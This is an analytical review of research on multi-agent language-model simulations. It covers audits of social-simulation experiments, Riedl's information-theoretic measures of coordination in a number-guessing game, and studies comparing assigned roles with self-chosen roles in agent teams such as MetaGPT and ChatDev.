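The third experiment was a version of the telephone game. In *Exploring Prosocial Irrationality for LLM Agents*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied the "rumor chain effect", the tendency of information to become distorted as it passes from person to person. They reported that agents' socially minded biases closely matched those of humans, although the "humans" in their experiments were also simulated. They prompted each agent to pass a message on in its own words "as accurately as possible".

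The audit team dropped the last four words and ran 100 chains of 15 agents with each version of the prompt. Without the demand for accuracy, messages drifted from the original text significantly faster, and the team says that the accuracy reported earlier "vanished". But Liu and colleagues were studying distortion, so the neutral prompt strengthened the rumour effect, which the leading prompt had been hiding.

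The fourth experiment, by Cho, Guntuku and Ungar (2025), tested herd behaviour by measuring whether an agent changed its answer to a multiple-choice question after reading that others had answered differently. The experimenters supplied those other answers as a written list. In the repeat, the agent discussed each of 2,152 questions with peers and had to work out their views from the conversation. It switched less often than when it read a list, and in some conditions the herd effect vanished. Overall, the odds of switching were 1.54 times as high with the list. For example, if 30% of agents switched after a conversation, about 40% would switch after reading the list.

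The new version is more natural, but the experimenters still influenced it by telling the peers in their prompts which answer to favour. The k-and-z experiment is a better test of self-organisation in this respect, because its agents' own choices changed the opinions that later agents read.

The effect that held was in the fifth experiment, on friendship networks. De Marzo, Pietronero and Garcia (2023) had agents join a network one at a time and choose friends from a list showing how many connections each member had. A few agents became hubs with far more connections than the rest. The number of connections per agent followed a power law, meaning that each time the number doubled, agents with that many connections became rarer by a constant factor. In the repeat, newcomers could not see the connection counts. They chatted with every member, wrote a one-sentence impression of each and chose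 friends based on those impressions.

The power law still fitted, and its exponent was not significantly different (2.13 against 1.90). The test was fairly weak, since the cost of the conversations limited the team to 300 agents instead of the original 2,500. If the pattern is real, it must have a different cause in the new version, because newcomers could not see how popular other agents were. Copies of one model may tend to choose the same kinds of personality. The 2023 study had also found a wide spread in the number of connections when agents saw only names, probably because the model is biased towards some names. A network can therefore have hubs even if agents do not take each other's choices into account.

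### Did recognition cause the results?

The audit team says that agents in the original balance experiment were recalling sociology textbooks. To support this, it tested each of its changes separately. Letting agents describe their views in their own words made almost no difference, giving them personalities lowered the share of balanced outcomes by 14 percentage points, and keeping them unaware of the experiment's purpose lowered it by 26.

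But according to the paper's methods, the team made agents "unaware" by no longer telling them how the others felt about each other. Without that information, an agent cannot identify its enemy's enemy and befriend it. The 26-point fall may therefore come from the missing information, whether or not the agents had recognised anything.

There is little direct evidence about what these agents recognised. All the 2026 models the team tested identified the balance experiment, but the agents in it ran on the much older Llama 3 70B. The team reports that its agents often cited Heider's theory in their reasoning. However, Cisneros-Velarde searched 230,400 explanations by agents running on the same model and found the phrase "social balance" in only three. "Dissonance", the psychological term for the discomfort of holding inconsistent attitudes, appeared in 13.8% of explanations in the setting where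 every group became balanced. These agents used an idea from psychology, but that does not show they knew they were in an experiment about it.

The recognition rates have a similar weakness, because a model that can identify an experiment when asked may not do so while taking part. The same problem arose in the dispute over recall in the naming game. The rates show how many experiments recognition could explain, but not how many results it does explain.

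The audit team suggests using models trained only on historical text, such as Talkie-13B, whose training data would not include later experiments. A model trained only on text written up to 1930 could not have learned Heider's theory from his writings. If groups of such agents still became balanced, recall of the theory could not be the reason. A failure to become balanced would be harder to interpret, because the model might just be worse at following a social situation.

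### Which requirements matter for self-organisation

The audit concerns claims about human society. The team says its principles do not apply to studies of whether a group of machines shows some behaviour, as long as the group is not meant to mirror a human one. Such studies do not need to be realistic. A separate review, *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, criticises researchers for often judging simulations by whether they look plausible. This is a serious problem when agents stand in for people, but data on people cannot show whether a group of agents organised itself.

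A group also does not need varied profiles, since identical agents can organise themselves as long as their agreement comes from interaction. Memory is not essential either, because the k-and-z agents reached agreement without it.

Self-organisation requires interaction by definition. The 92.6% pass rate is only mildly reassuring, however, because a study passes if one agent's output reaches another, even if it has no effect on the second agent. Moltbook would pass, for example, although Li, Li and Zhou found almost no influence between its agents.

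Minimal control also matters for self-organisation, but the audit defines it more strictly than necessary. If a prompt tells agents to show a human bias, the experiment cannot show that they have it naturally. A claim of self-organisation, however, fails only if the prompt describes the order that appears in the group. In the Game of Life, the designer chose every rule, but no rule describes the shapes that result. Similarly, the fake-news prompt gave each agent a habit without stating how many agents should end up believing the story. Some prompts that the audit counts as steering would therefore be acceptable in a study of self-organisation, though the audit does not show how many.

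Whether agents are unaware of the expected result matters in some cases. If they recall a strategy, as they may in the naming game, that does little to weaken the claim of self-organisation. But if they know the expected result and each can produce its part alone, the group may look organised even though its members don't influence each other. Running the same prompts on isolated agents, as Erisken and colleagues did with moral judgements, helps to check for this.

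A prompt can also shape the result without leading the agents. *Stop drawing scientific claims from LLM social simulations without robustness audits* (Ye et al., 2026) tested small changes to the format of personas and the wording of instructions in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or betray the other. One change shifted the rate of cooperation by 76 percentage points in one model and by 1 point in another. Cisneros-Velarde's two wordings, "appraisal" and "opinion", could both pass a check for leading instructions, because neither is an instruction to form balanced friendships. A researcher has to run both to find out that the result depends on the choice between them, and has to do so again for each new model.

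## A number-guessing game that measures coordination with information theory

If small changes to a prompt can change what a group does, researchers can use the prompt as an experimental treatment. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) gave each of 600 groups of agents one of three prompts for a guessing game, then measured how the members of each group coordinated. The measures come from information theory, the mathematics of how much knowing one quantity helps predict another. La Malfa and colleagues found that most work on emergence lacks a test that a group can fail, and these measures provide one. Riedl found faint signs of coordination under all three prompts, but the prompt meant to make agents coordinate did not help them win.

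### Ten guesses and a hidden total

In every round, ten agents each name a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group wins if the numbers add up to a hidden target. Otherwise, the program tells every agent only whether the total was too high or too low. Agents can't exchange messages or see one another's guesses, so they can affect one another only through this feedback. They also don't know how many others are playing.

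The obvious strategy is binary search, which means guessing the middle of the range that is still possible and then discarding the half that the feedback rules out. This works well for one player but badly for ten identical ones. A web page about the study (Riedl, 2026) gives the example of a target of 55. If every agent guesses 5, the total of 50 is too low, and if every agent guesses 6, the total of 60 is too high. The group can alternate between these guesses forever. It would win if five agents guessed 5 and five guessed 6, but no agent knows which number to guess. Earlier research found that groups of people solve the game reliably by taking on different roles.

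Riedl first ran 7,150 trial games with GPT-4.1. Each extra member lowered a group's odds of winning by about 8%. A higher temperature, which makes a model's word choices more random, raised the odds, probably because randomness can lead identical agents to make different guesses. The main experiment used groups of ten agents, which seemed the hardest size, at a temperature of 1. Riedl tested each prompt on 200 groups.

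| Prompt | Character | Instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | None | Start with binary search and guess the midpoint. Always follow the group feedback. |
| Persona | One of 20 that GPT-4.1 wrote, such as a Serbian quantum-computing engineer who likes classical music | The same |
| Theory of mind | As in the persona prompt | The same, but as a secondary approach, think about what others might guess, consider whether they are "guessing higher or lower", and adjust "to complement the group" |

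In psychology, theory of mind is the ability to reason about what others think. Every group that received the theory-of-mind instruction also had personas, so the instruction's effects may depend on the personas.

All three prompts recommend the strategy that makes identical agents swing back and forth. To win, the agents in a group usually have to act less alike than their instructions suggest.

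### Redundancy and synergy

The uncertainty about a quantity *Y* is its entropy, *H*(*Y*) = −Σ *p*(*y*) log₂ *p*(*y*). A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. The mutual information between *X* and *Y* is the amount by which knowing *X* reduces the uncertainty about *Y*:

*I*(*X*; *Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *X*)

Here *H*(*Y* | *X*) is the uncertainty about *Y* that remains once *X* is known.

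Suppose *X*₁ and *X*₂ are fair coin tosses, recorded as 0 or 1, and *Y* is their exclusive-or, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Someone who knows only one toss still has an even chance of guessing *Y*, so each toss alone gives 0 bits of information about *Y*. Someone who knows both tosses knows *Y* for certain, so together they give 1 bit. This bit is synergy, because it is available only from the two tosses together.

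Now suppose that *X*₁, *X*₂ and *Y* are three copies of the same toss. Either source alone gives the full bit about *Y*, and the two together give no more, so their information is redundant. *Greater than the parts* (Mediano, Rosas and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with eyesight. Information about colour is redundant because it remains when either eye closes, but some information about depth is synergistic because it comes from combining what the two eyes see.

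Most real cases are mixtures, which a method called partial information decomposition splits into four parts:

*I*(*X*₁, *X*₂; *Y*) = redundancy + unique to *X*₁ + unique to *X*₂ + synergy

The information from *X*₁ alone equals the redundancy plus the part unique to *X*₁, and likewise for *X*₂. That makes three equations with four unknowns, so researchers have to choose a definition of redundancy before they can calculate the rest. A common choice is the smaller of *I*(*X*₁; *Y*) and *I*(*X*₂; *Y*). The table shows the results of this definition for three cases, in bits.

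| Case | *X*₁ alone | *X*₂ alone | Both | Redundancy | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Y* is the exclusive-or of two fair bits | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| *X*₁, *X*₂ and *Y* are identical bits | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| *Y* is a list of two unrelated fair bits, *X*₁ and *X*₂ | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The rule gives a troubling result in the last row, where each source supplies a different half of *Y*. One would expect 1 bit of unique information from each source and no synergy. The rule instead counts 1 bit as redundant because each source gives 1 bit about *Y*, even though the bits are different. It must then count the remaining bit as synergy. The older definition by Williams and Beer, which Riedl mainly used, gives the same answer. In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) acknowledge that the smaller-of-the-two rule can report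 redundancy between uncorrelated sources.

Riedl and Rosas also propose counting a system's behaviour as emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about an outcome that matters for the task. An exclusive-or passes this test but fails Bedau's, because anyone can work out the answer without a simulation. Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling emergences*, consider Bedau's definition ill-suited to the questions they want to answer, which are about parts and wholes.

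### Measuring coordination in the game

Riedl subtracts a tenth of the target from each agent's guess. The result, *X*ₖ for agent *k*, is how far the guess is above or below an equal share. The sum of the ten values is the group error, *V*. The program then reduces each *X*ₖ and *V* to "high" or "low", so each carries at most 1 bit. A prime marks a variable's value in the next round.

The practical criterion compares the whole with its parts:

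*S* = *I*(*V*; *V*′) − [*I*(*X*₁; *V*′) + … + *I*(*X*₁₀; *V*′)]

*S* is positive if the current group error predicts the next one better than the ten guesses do when their separate contributions are added up. In the theory of Rosas and colleagues, a positive value is sufficient for emergence, but a negative value is inconclusive. If ten identical agents each predict the next error perfectly, *S* is 1 − 10 = −9, because the formula subtracts the same bit ten times. *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems* (Sas, Rosas and colleagues, 2026) shows that this repeated subtraction can hide emergence, especially in large groups.

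Pairwise synergy, which Riedl calls emergence capacity, does not use the group error. For each of the 45 pairs of agents, Riedl decomposes the information that the two current guesses give about the pair's next two guesses:

*I*(*X*ᵢ, *X*ⱼ; (*X*ᵢ′, *X*ⱼ′)) = redundancy + unique to *i* + unique to *j* + synergy

The group's score is the median synergy. The target is a list of two values, as in the troubling row of the table. If two agents each switch between high and low in a regular pattern of their own, their next guesses are fully predictable, and the formula can give them 1 bit of synergy even if neither influences the other. The underlying limitation, described by Mediano and colleagues, is that a decomposition that treats the joint future as a single target cannot show which source affects which part of it.

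The last two measures apply to groups of three agents:

*I*₃ = *I*(*X*ᵢ, *X*ⱼ, *X*ₖ; *V*′)

*G*₃ = *I*₃ − (the most that any two of the three give about *V*′)

*I*₃ measures how well three agents' guesses predict the next group error, and *G*₃, the triplet gain, measures how much of that prediction requires all three guesses. If three agents make identical guesses that predict the error perfectly, *I*₃ is 1 and *G*₃ is 0. If the next error were high exactly when an odd number of the three guessed high, both measures would be 1. Riedl takes the median over all 120 triplets and interprets a high *I*₃ as a sign that the agents are aligned on the goal.

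### What each shuffle rules out

In a game of only 15 rounds, some guesses will line up with the next round's error by luck, which makes random data look informative. Adding more agents or categories makes this worse, so Riedl compares each group with shuffled versions of its own data.

A row shuffle redistributes the guesses among the agents within each round. Each round's total stays the same, but no agent keeps a consistent role. If the real group scores higher than the shuffled versions, the result depends on which agent made which guess, not just on the totals.

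A column shuffle changes the timing. The main text describes shifting the agents' records in time, so that each agent keeps its own pattern but no longer lines up with the others. This would rule out agents that merely follow separate patterns. The appendix instead describes moving blocks of two rounds while keeping all the agents together. This tests whether the order of the rounds matters, so it rules out luck in a short record but not separate patterns. It does account for strict alternation between high and low, because high-low blocks still alternate in any order and the shuffled data therefore score as high as the real data. But the shuffle breaks up slower trends, so Riedl removes each agent's straight-line trend in one check and, in another, subtracts the guesses of simulated agents that follow binary search exactly.

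A group can still get a positive score without any division of roles. Suppose nine agents each guess high or low, and each independently has a 60% chance of going against the last error. The group error then gives about 0.163 bits of information about the next error, and each agent's guess gives about 0.0158 bits. The practical criterion is 0.163 − 9 × 0.0158, or about 0.02 bits. This is positive even though the agents only react to the same feedback, each with some randomness. The simulated searchers do not cover this case because they involve no randomness, so they all make the same guess. A row shuffle would show that the score does not depend on roles, since swapping interchangeable agents makes no difference, but the corrected scores in the results below come from the block shuffle.

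Rosas and colleagues give a purer example from their own theory. The elements of a system take random values, but whether their sum is odd or even tends to persist from one moment to the next. The system passes the test for emergence, although they say its elements do not interact. A positive score therefore describes how information is distributed in a group, and does not by itself show that the members have adjusted to one another.

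### Synergy and alignment under the three prompts

The table gives Riedl's main results for GPT-4.1. The *p*-values in its first row come from tests of whether a typical group scored above its shuffled versions after trends were removed.

| Measure | Plain | Persona | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical criterion | *p* = 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | *p* = 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ | *p* = 0.02 |
| Groups with significant pairwise synergy | 37% | 44% | 18% |
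| *I*₃ as a share of the group error's entropy | Indistinguishable from zero | Indistinguishable from zero | Well above zero |

Both measures of synergy give positive results under every prompt, but the evidence is weakest with the theory-of-mind prompt. Pairwise synergy under that prompt was not significant at the usual threshold after bias correction (*p* = 0.099), although the web page describes it as significantly elevated.

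Riedl's case for the theory-of-mind prompt relies on a stricter check. When the program sorted guesses into three levels instead of two and subtracted the guesses of the simulated searchers, only the theory-of-mind groups had significant pairwise synergy (*p* = 0.025). When it removed straight-line trends instead, the plain and persona groups passed easily and the theory-of-mind groups failed (*p* = 0.991). Riedl prefers the simulated searchers because they are a better model of agents that do not coordinate. That preference is reasonable, but the evidence is weak because the ordering reverses with the choice of baseline. In a further check of the first ten rounds, only the theory-of-mind groups passed the practical criterion (*p* = 0.028).

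The theory-of-mind prompt had its clearest effect on *I*₃, which was higher than under either of the other prompts. Riedl and Rosas describe this as a move from a chaotic state to a stable one. However, the triplet gain was lower than under the plain prompt (*p* = 0.036), and in their summary they locate the synergy in "agent pairs, not triplets". So three agents' guesses predicted the next error better, but the third agent's guesses added little to the prediction from the best two.

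High predictability is also a doubtful sign that agents are aligned on the goal, because a group that swings regularly between too high and too low is very predictable but never wins. Groups running on Llama 3.1 8B swung in this way. Riedl found a significant *I*₃ in 15.8% of them, compared with 2% of the GPT-4.1 groups, and attributed it to the swings. The rise in *I*₃ with the theory-of-mind prompt could therefore mean that agents were pursuing the target together or that they were swinging more regularly.

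Riedl used three statistical models to test whether agents took on different roles. The first assumes that all agents behave alike apart from changes between rounds. The second allows some agents to guess consistently higher than others, and the third also allows agents to change their guesses at different speeds. Agents differed significantly in many groups, more often with personas than without, and most often with the theory-of-mind prompt. One agent given the theory-of-mind prompt reasoned that if others picked 9 or 10, "my 8 will help cover the lower part".

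These differences could arise without interaction, because an agent's persona stays in its prompt for the whole game. A cautious character might guess low in every round even if it played alone. Riedl found that no particular persona affected a group's success or synergy, but that result doesn't show whether personas affect individual agents' habits.

### How 3.5% can be highly significant

For the practical criterion, about 3.5% of the GPT-4.1 groups had a *p*-value below 0.05, which is less than the roughly 5% expected by chance. Yet when Riedl combined the *p*-values from all the groups, the combined *p*-value was below 10⁻¹⁶.

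Both can be true because the combined test, Fisher's method, uses every *p*-value and not just those below 0.05. It adds them up on a logarithmic scale:

*F* = −2 × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*₆₀₀)

If there is no effect in any group, *F* should be about 1,200, give or take 49. If every group instead had a *p*-value of 0.2, none would be significant alone, but *F* would be about 1,931, which is practically impossible by chance. Weak evidence from many groups can therefore add up to very strong evidence overall.

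The appendix suggests that this happened. It reports each group's score minus the median score of its shuffled versions. With trends removed, the median difference was 0.07 bits, and the middle half of the groups lay between −0.04 and 0.17 bits. Most groups therefore scored slightly higher than their shuffled versions, and few scored much higher. The effect is small, since the group error could in principle provide a full bit of information about its next value.

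A combined *p*-value measures how hard it is to explain the results by chance, not how large the effect is. If 20 groups each had a *p*-value of 0.2, the combined value would be about 0.009. With 600 such groups, it would be far below 10⁻¹⁶, even though no group would be better coordinated. If the shuffled data were a slightly unfair comparison that made every *p*-value a little too low, combining that many groups with Fisher's method would also produce a very small value.

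The share of Llama 3.1 8B groups with a *p*-value below 0.05 was 3.3%, almost the same as for GPT-4.1, but their combined *p*-value was 1, so the share alone is not very informative. Most of these groups must have scored lower than their shuffled versions, probably because agents that change their guesses together carry the same information and the formula subtracts it ten times.

The correction also changes what a positive score means. Rosas and colleagues prove that a positive value of the uncorrected formula is sufficient for emergence, but a positive corrected score shows only that a group scored higher than its shuffled versions. For example, a group that scores −1.0 when its shuffled versions score −1.1 has a corrected score of 0.1 without meeting the condition for emergence. Shuffled groups can score well below zero, and subtracting a negative number raises the result, which is why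 the highest corrected score was 4.88 bits even though the uncorrected formula can never exceed 1 bit here.

The other measures give stronger evidence at the level of single groups. About 32% of the groups had significant pairwise synergy and 20% had a significant triplet gain, both far more than 5%. However, pairwise synergy can be a full bit for two agents with separate habits.

### Did coordination help the groups win?

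The three prompts led to no significant difference in GPT-4.1's success rate, so Riedl looked for a link between coordination and success among the groups. A game ends when the group wins, so groups that fail have more time to develop patterns and can appear better coordinated. To avoid this bias, Riedl measured synergy and redundancy in the first ten rounds only. About 23% of the groups had finished by then, and Riedl adjusted for their absence by giving more weight to remaining groups whose targets made an early finish likely.

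Synergy and redundancy predicted success only in combination, with an interaction coefficient of 0.24 (*p* = 0.014). In a model of the odds of winning, this means that one extra unit of redundancy multiplies the effect of one extra unit of synergy by *e*^0.24, or about 1.27. Riedl interprets this to mean that a group needs both a shared aim and different contributions to it, as research on human teams has found. This fits the game well, since all ten agents must follow the feedback but must not all follow it in the same way. But Riedl randomised only the prompts, so whatever made some groups more synergistic may also have helped them win in another way.

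A mediation analysis tested whether the theory-of-mind prompt helped groups succeed by increasing synergy. The prompt's estimated effect through synergy was a 3.4 percentage point increase in the chance of winning, with a 95% interval from just below zero to 7 points (*p* = 0.053). Riedl calls this result marginal in the main text but significant in the appendix. The result also fits poorly with those for complete games, in which the theory-of-mind prompt had the smallest share of groups with significant pairwise synergy. The analysis of early rounds used different estimates, so the findings do not strictly contradict each other, but together they are weak evidence that the prompt helped by increasing synergy.

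Riedl also does not claim that ten agents play better than one. A single agent that could choose any total from 0 to 500 would need at most nine guesses.

### Four other models

Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models, all released in 2025 or earlier. The table shows the share of groups that won and, in the last column, the combined *p*-value for the practical criterion.

| Model | Plain | Persona | Theory of mind | Practical criterion |
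|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% | 0.015 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% | 0.662 |
| Qwen3 235B | 51% | 71% | 58% | 0.0002 |

Personas seem to have helped more than the instruction to think about others. With 100 groups per prompt, Gemini and Qwen3 groups won significantly more often with the persona prompt than with the plain one (*p* of about 0.02 and 0.004, respectively). Adding the theory-of-mind instruction did not clearly help any model further, and three of the four won less often with it than with personas alone. Riedl suggests that the smallest model lacks the ability to reason about other agents.

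The measures do not match success well across models. Gemini groups won most often, yet their combined test for the practical criterion was not significant. Under two of the three prompts, they did pass the other version of the test, which uses corrected scores. Llama 3.1 8B groups had a highly significant *I*₃ but rarely won, while Qwen3 groups had no significant *I*₃ and won more than half their games. Differences between agents were not enough for success either, since they were significant in at least 80% of the Llama 3.1 8B groups under every prompt.

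Qwen3, which Riedl describes as a reasoning model, had the additional problem of repeating the same reasoning once a single player's guesses could no longer explain the feedback. An agent might note that 8 had been too low and 9 too high, conclude that no whole number could be right, and reread the instructions, overlooking that other agents' guesses had changed too. Other agents realised this but couldn't settle on what the others were doing. Some tried assigning them numbers, and some treated them as constant because the prompt recommended binary search. Riedl calls this "paralysis under coordination ambiguity". It persisted at a temperature of 1, so randomness in word choice was not enough to stop the repetition.

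Riedl reduced the problem by adding a line that told agents to repeat their last guess if they found themselves re-evaluating it more than once. This line may also have helped groups reach the target, by making some agents hold still while others moved. In the example with a target of 55, a group wins if half the agents stay at 5 while the other half move to 6. Qwen3's results are not a clean replication, because the added line could itself break the swings.

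### Can an effect that a prompt switches on be emergent?

Riedl and Rosas call the theory-of-mind prompt a "control parameter", meaning a setting that moves a system from one kind of behaviour to another. Temperature is one such setting for a magnet, whose atoms line up as it cools. This order is self-organised because the temperature does not determine which way the atoms point. An effect can therefore depend on an outside setting and still be emergent.

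Unlike a temperature, a prompt can describe the result. The theory-of-mind prompt instructs agents to consider whether others are guessing higher or lower and to complement them. If a group then divides into high and low guessers, the designer suggested that division, but the allocation of roles may still be self-organised. The prompt does not specify which agents should guess high or by how much, and with no messages and no coordinator, the agents could settle this only through their personas, chance and the feedback.

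The plain groups are a better place to look for emergence because their prompt does not mention roles, their agents have no personas, and everyone gets the same advice. Even so, their agents differed significantly in 64% to 89% of cases, depending on which of the four other models they ran on. They could become different because each agent reads its own past guesses, so a random difference in an early round can carry over into later ones. Nobody specified these differences, but they were often useless, as the Llama 3.1 8B groups show. The synergy that Riedl measured in GPT-4.1's plain groups is also small enough that agents reacting separately to the same feedback might account for it.

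Two changes to the experiment would help settle the matter. One is a prompt that asks agents to think about what others might guess but does not mention roles or complementing the group. If *I*₃ and the differences between agents still rose as much as before, the description of roles in the designer's prompt could not be the cause. The other is a replay test, which would give isolated agents the feedback recorded in earlier games and would suit this game as well as the naming game. Any roles that still appeared would not depend on interaction.

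## Assigned roles against self-chosen roles

Riedl's agents often developed different guessing habits although nobody had given them different jobs, but the differences did not reliably help them win. Most designers of working systems write roles into the prompts instead of waiting for such differences to appear. In a large experiment in March 2026, groups whose agents chose their own roles outscored groups with a coordinator. This does not establish that assigning roles is a mistake, because the agents that chose their roles could also read one another's finished work, and either difference could explain the higher scores.

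### Software companies made of prompts

Two systems from 2023 copied the organisation of a software company. *MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) gives its agents five jobs. Each agent's prompt contains a name, a profile, a goal and constraints, and the company's standard operating procedures become a sequence of prompts. The product manager turns the user's request into a requirements document, the architect turns that into a list of files and interfaces, the project manager divides up the work, the engineer writes the code and the quality-assurance engineer tests it.

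The agents publish documents in set formats to a shared message pool instead of chatting. Each agent subscribes to the kinds of document its job requires and starts work only when everything it depends on has arrived.

*ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) divides software development into design, coding and testing, and divides those phases into five subtasks. Two agents, an instructor and an assistant, settle each subtask through conversation. The agents' roles include chief executive, chief technology officer, programmer, reviewer and tester. Before answering, the assistant can ask for a missing detail, such as the exact name of a software library, which makes it less likely to invent one. The conversation ends after two revisions that leave the code unchanged, or after ten rounds.

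The designers of both systems fixed the roles, the order of work and the handovers, so neither system organises itself. Each team found its own system better than the other's. Hong and colleagues rated the programs the systems wrote for seven tasks on a scale from 1 to 4, and MetaGPT averaged 3.75 against ChatDev's 2.25. Qian and colleagues used an automatic quality score from 0 to 1 on a different set of tasks, and ChatDev scored 0.40 against MetaGPT's 0.15.

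### What a role prompt contains

Both teams tested whether the roles mattered. Hong and colleagues started with an engineer alone, whose programs got the lowest rating, 1.0, and needed ten manual corrections. When they added a product manager, an architect and a project manager, the rating rose to 4.0 and the corrections fell to 2.5. But each added role was another agent making its own model calls, so the gain could have come from the extra computation.

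Qian and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by keeping the agents and deleting the roles from their system prompts. Quality fell from 0.40 to 0.22, the largest drop in their ablation, mainly because the share of programs that ran fell from 88% to 58%. In their examples, a programmer whose role included a preference for graphical interfaces wrote programs with windows and buttons, while a programmer without a role wrote command-line programs. A "careful reviewer for bug detection" was more likely to find bugs. These roles are partly instructions about how to do the work, so losing those instructions may explain the drop.

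*Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (Orogat, Rostam and Mansour, 2026) tested the effect of job titles separately from that of instructions. GPT-4o-mini analysed five datasets, either with no role or with a title such as "data scientist" or "engineer". The titles made almost no difference. On a dataset from the review site Yelp, the model scored 41.9 out of 100 for classification with no role and the same with each of four titles. Adding a procedure written by an expert raised the score to 96 with no title and to 100 with any of the four. The test used one model working alone, and that model was old by 2026, but the result fits the ChatDev examples.

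A role title can still help the other agents identify who knows what. In *TeamGym* (2026), each participant in a legal task held a different piece of information and had a description of the subject it covered. A coordinator chose who spoke next. Shuffling only the descriptions among the participants lowered the average score by 30.7 percentage points.

### How much better roles helped

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied failures in seven popular frameworks with six expert annotators, and identified 14 kinds in three groups. Some failures come from the system's design, as when an agent ignores its role. Others come from misalignment between agents, meaning that they work at cross purposes or lose information as they communicate. The rest come from poor checking, as when one agent accepts another's result without verifying it.

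They then tried to repair ChatDev. It solved 8 of 32 programming tasks (25.0%) with its original design, 11 (34.4%) with rewritten role prompts and 13 (40.6%) with a changed structure. Even if the changed structure solved all eight tasks that the original design had solved, the gain of five would give a *p*-value of 0.06, above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. Similar repairs to another framework, AG2, had mixed results. Better roles may have helped a little, but ChatDev still failed most of the tasks.

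### Four protocols and what each agent sees

Agents might do better by choosing their own roles if designers write poor ones. The March 2026 experiment tested this with eight models, groups of 4 to 256 agents and eight coordination protocols. It mainly compared four of the protocols, which differ in what an agent sees before it acts.

| Protocol | What an agent sees before acting | Who decides the roles |
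|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | One agent's plan for the task | The coordinator |
| Sequential | The finished work of every agent before it in a fixed order | Each agent, when its turn comes |
| Broadcast | What the other agents say they intend to do | Each agent, after the announcements |
| Shared | A record of what agents did in earlier tasks | Each agent, without seeing current work |

The paper describes the shared protocol as near-total autonomy. It calls the sequential protocol a hybrid because the designer fixes the order but the agents choose their roles.

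The sequential protocol performed best. In groups of 16 agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, it scored 0.875 on tasks with several phases, 14% higher than the coordinator's 0.767. In an earlier pilot, it scored 0.724, 44% higher than the shared protocol's 0.503. The author calls this the "endogeneity paradox": a group organises itself best with a little imposed structure, rather than total control or total freedom.

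Whether groups benefited from organising themselves depended on the model. Groups running on GLM-5, a weaker model, scored 0.519 when they organised themselves freely and 0.574 with a fixed structure. The author infers that agents can organise themselves only if they can judge their own competence, reason through many steps and follow a protocol. That is plausible, but comparing a few models can't show which of these abilities GLM-5 lacked.

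The scores of groups with 64 and 256 agents did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.61), although the larger groups cost 4.6 times as much to run. The author presents this as the ability to scale without losing quality, but it also means that the 192 extra agents brought no detectable improvement in score.

### Freedom or information?

Agents in the pilot chose their own roles under both protocols, so the 44% advantage is not evidence for or against letting them choose. The difference must come from the fixed order and from what the agents could see. A sequential agent reads what its predecessors have just written about the task, while an agent under the shared protocol reads a record of earlier tasks, which may not be relevant.

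The comparison with the coordinator changes both who decides the roles and what information the agents have. The coordinator's workers get a plan made before anyone has done any work, while the last of 16 sequential agents gets the work of the other 15 and can fill gaps or correct mistakes whatever its role is. The author explains the result this way too, comparing the sequential protocol to a sports draft in which each team knows all the earlier picks, but then advises designers to give agents a mission and a protocol, "not a pre-assigned role". The experiment does not support the advice against pre-assigned roles, because no group combined assigned roles with access to earlier agents' work.

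*Beyond Division of Labor* (Yang, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly this kind of confound can mislead. In the experiment, a Planner, an Executor and a Reviewer took turns on competition mathematics problems, for up to six cycles per problem. If the Reviewer approved an answer, the program submitted it to an evaluator model that had the correct solution. The evaluator passed the answer or failed it with a hint. In a second version, the researchers deleted the roles and gave all three agents the same short prompt. The order of turns, the shared history and the limit on model calls stayed the same.

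They ran the team without roles twice, once with the evaluator's feedback in its prompts and once without. The table shows how often teams running on the model gemma-4 recovered, meaning they reached the right answer after getting it wrong the first time.

| Team | Problems recovered |
|---|---|
| Roles, with feedback | 22% |
| No roles, without feedback | 5% |
| No roles, with feedback | 61% |

The third row reverses the conclusion a reader would draw from the first two alone, that roles quadruple the recovery rate. This mistake is easy to make because the original team received feedback through a slot in its role prompts, so a researcher who deletes those prompts can delete the feedback without noticing.

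The roles did not improve the first answers either. Accuracy was the same with and without roles for gemma-4, about the same for Llama 3.3, and five percentage points higher without roles for gpt-oss.

The team with roles seems to have recovered less often mainly because its Reviewer was reluctant to approve answers. The team submitted 1.27 answers per failed problem, against 3.20 for the team without roles, so it got fewer hints. When Yang and colleagues kept the role prompts but submitted an answer in every cycle, recovery on a set of 400 problems rose from 20% to 61%. They ran this test only once, with one model, and added it after their planned analyses. The result also depends on an evaluator that knows the answers and doesn't penalise submissions. If submissions were penalised, a cautious Reviewer might be useful. Even so, the lower recovery rate apparently came from one agent's control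 over access to hints, not from the division of labour.

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* found self-assignment less efficient than assignment in advance. A fixed order adds another risk, that agents will trust earlier work without checking it. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a pipeline of agents that had to estimate the probability of an event. The later agents did not check whether the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence, and the pipeline produced a confident forecast. The sequential protocol could fail in the same way, since its agents also see earlier work.

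### What 5,006 role names show

The experiment's most quoted finding is that eight agents produced 5,006 different role names over many tasks. The agents rarely kept a role from one task to the next, and the author takes this as evidence that roles emerge from the work.

Oddly, groups of 64 agents produced 5,010 role names, only four more than groups of eight. If every agent chose a role for every task, the larger groups should have produced far more names unless they did far fewer tasks or ran out of new ideas. They don't seem to have run out, since 91% of their roles were unique.

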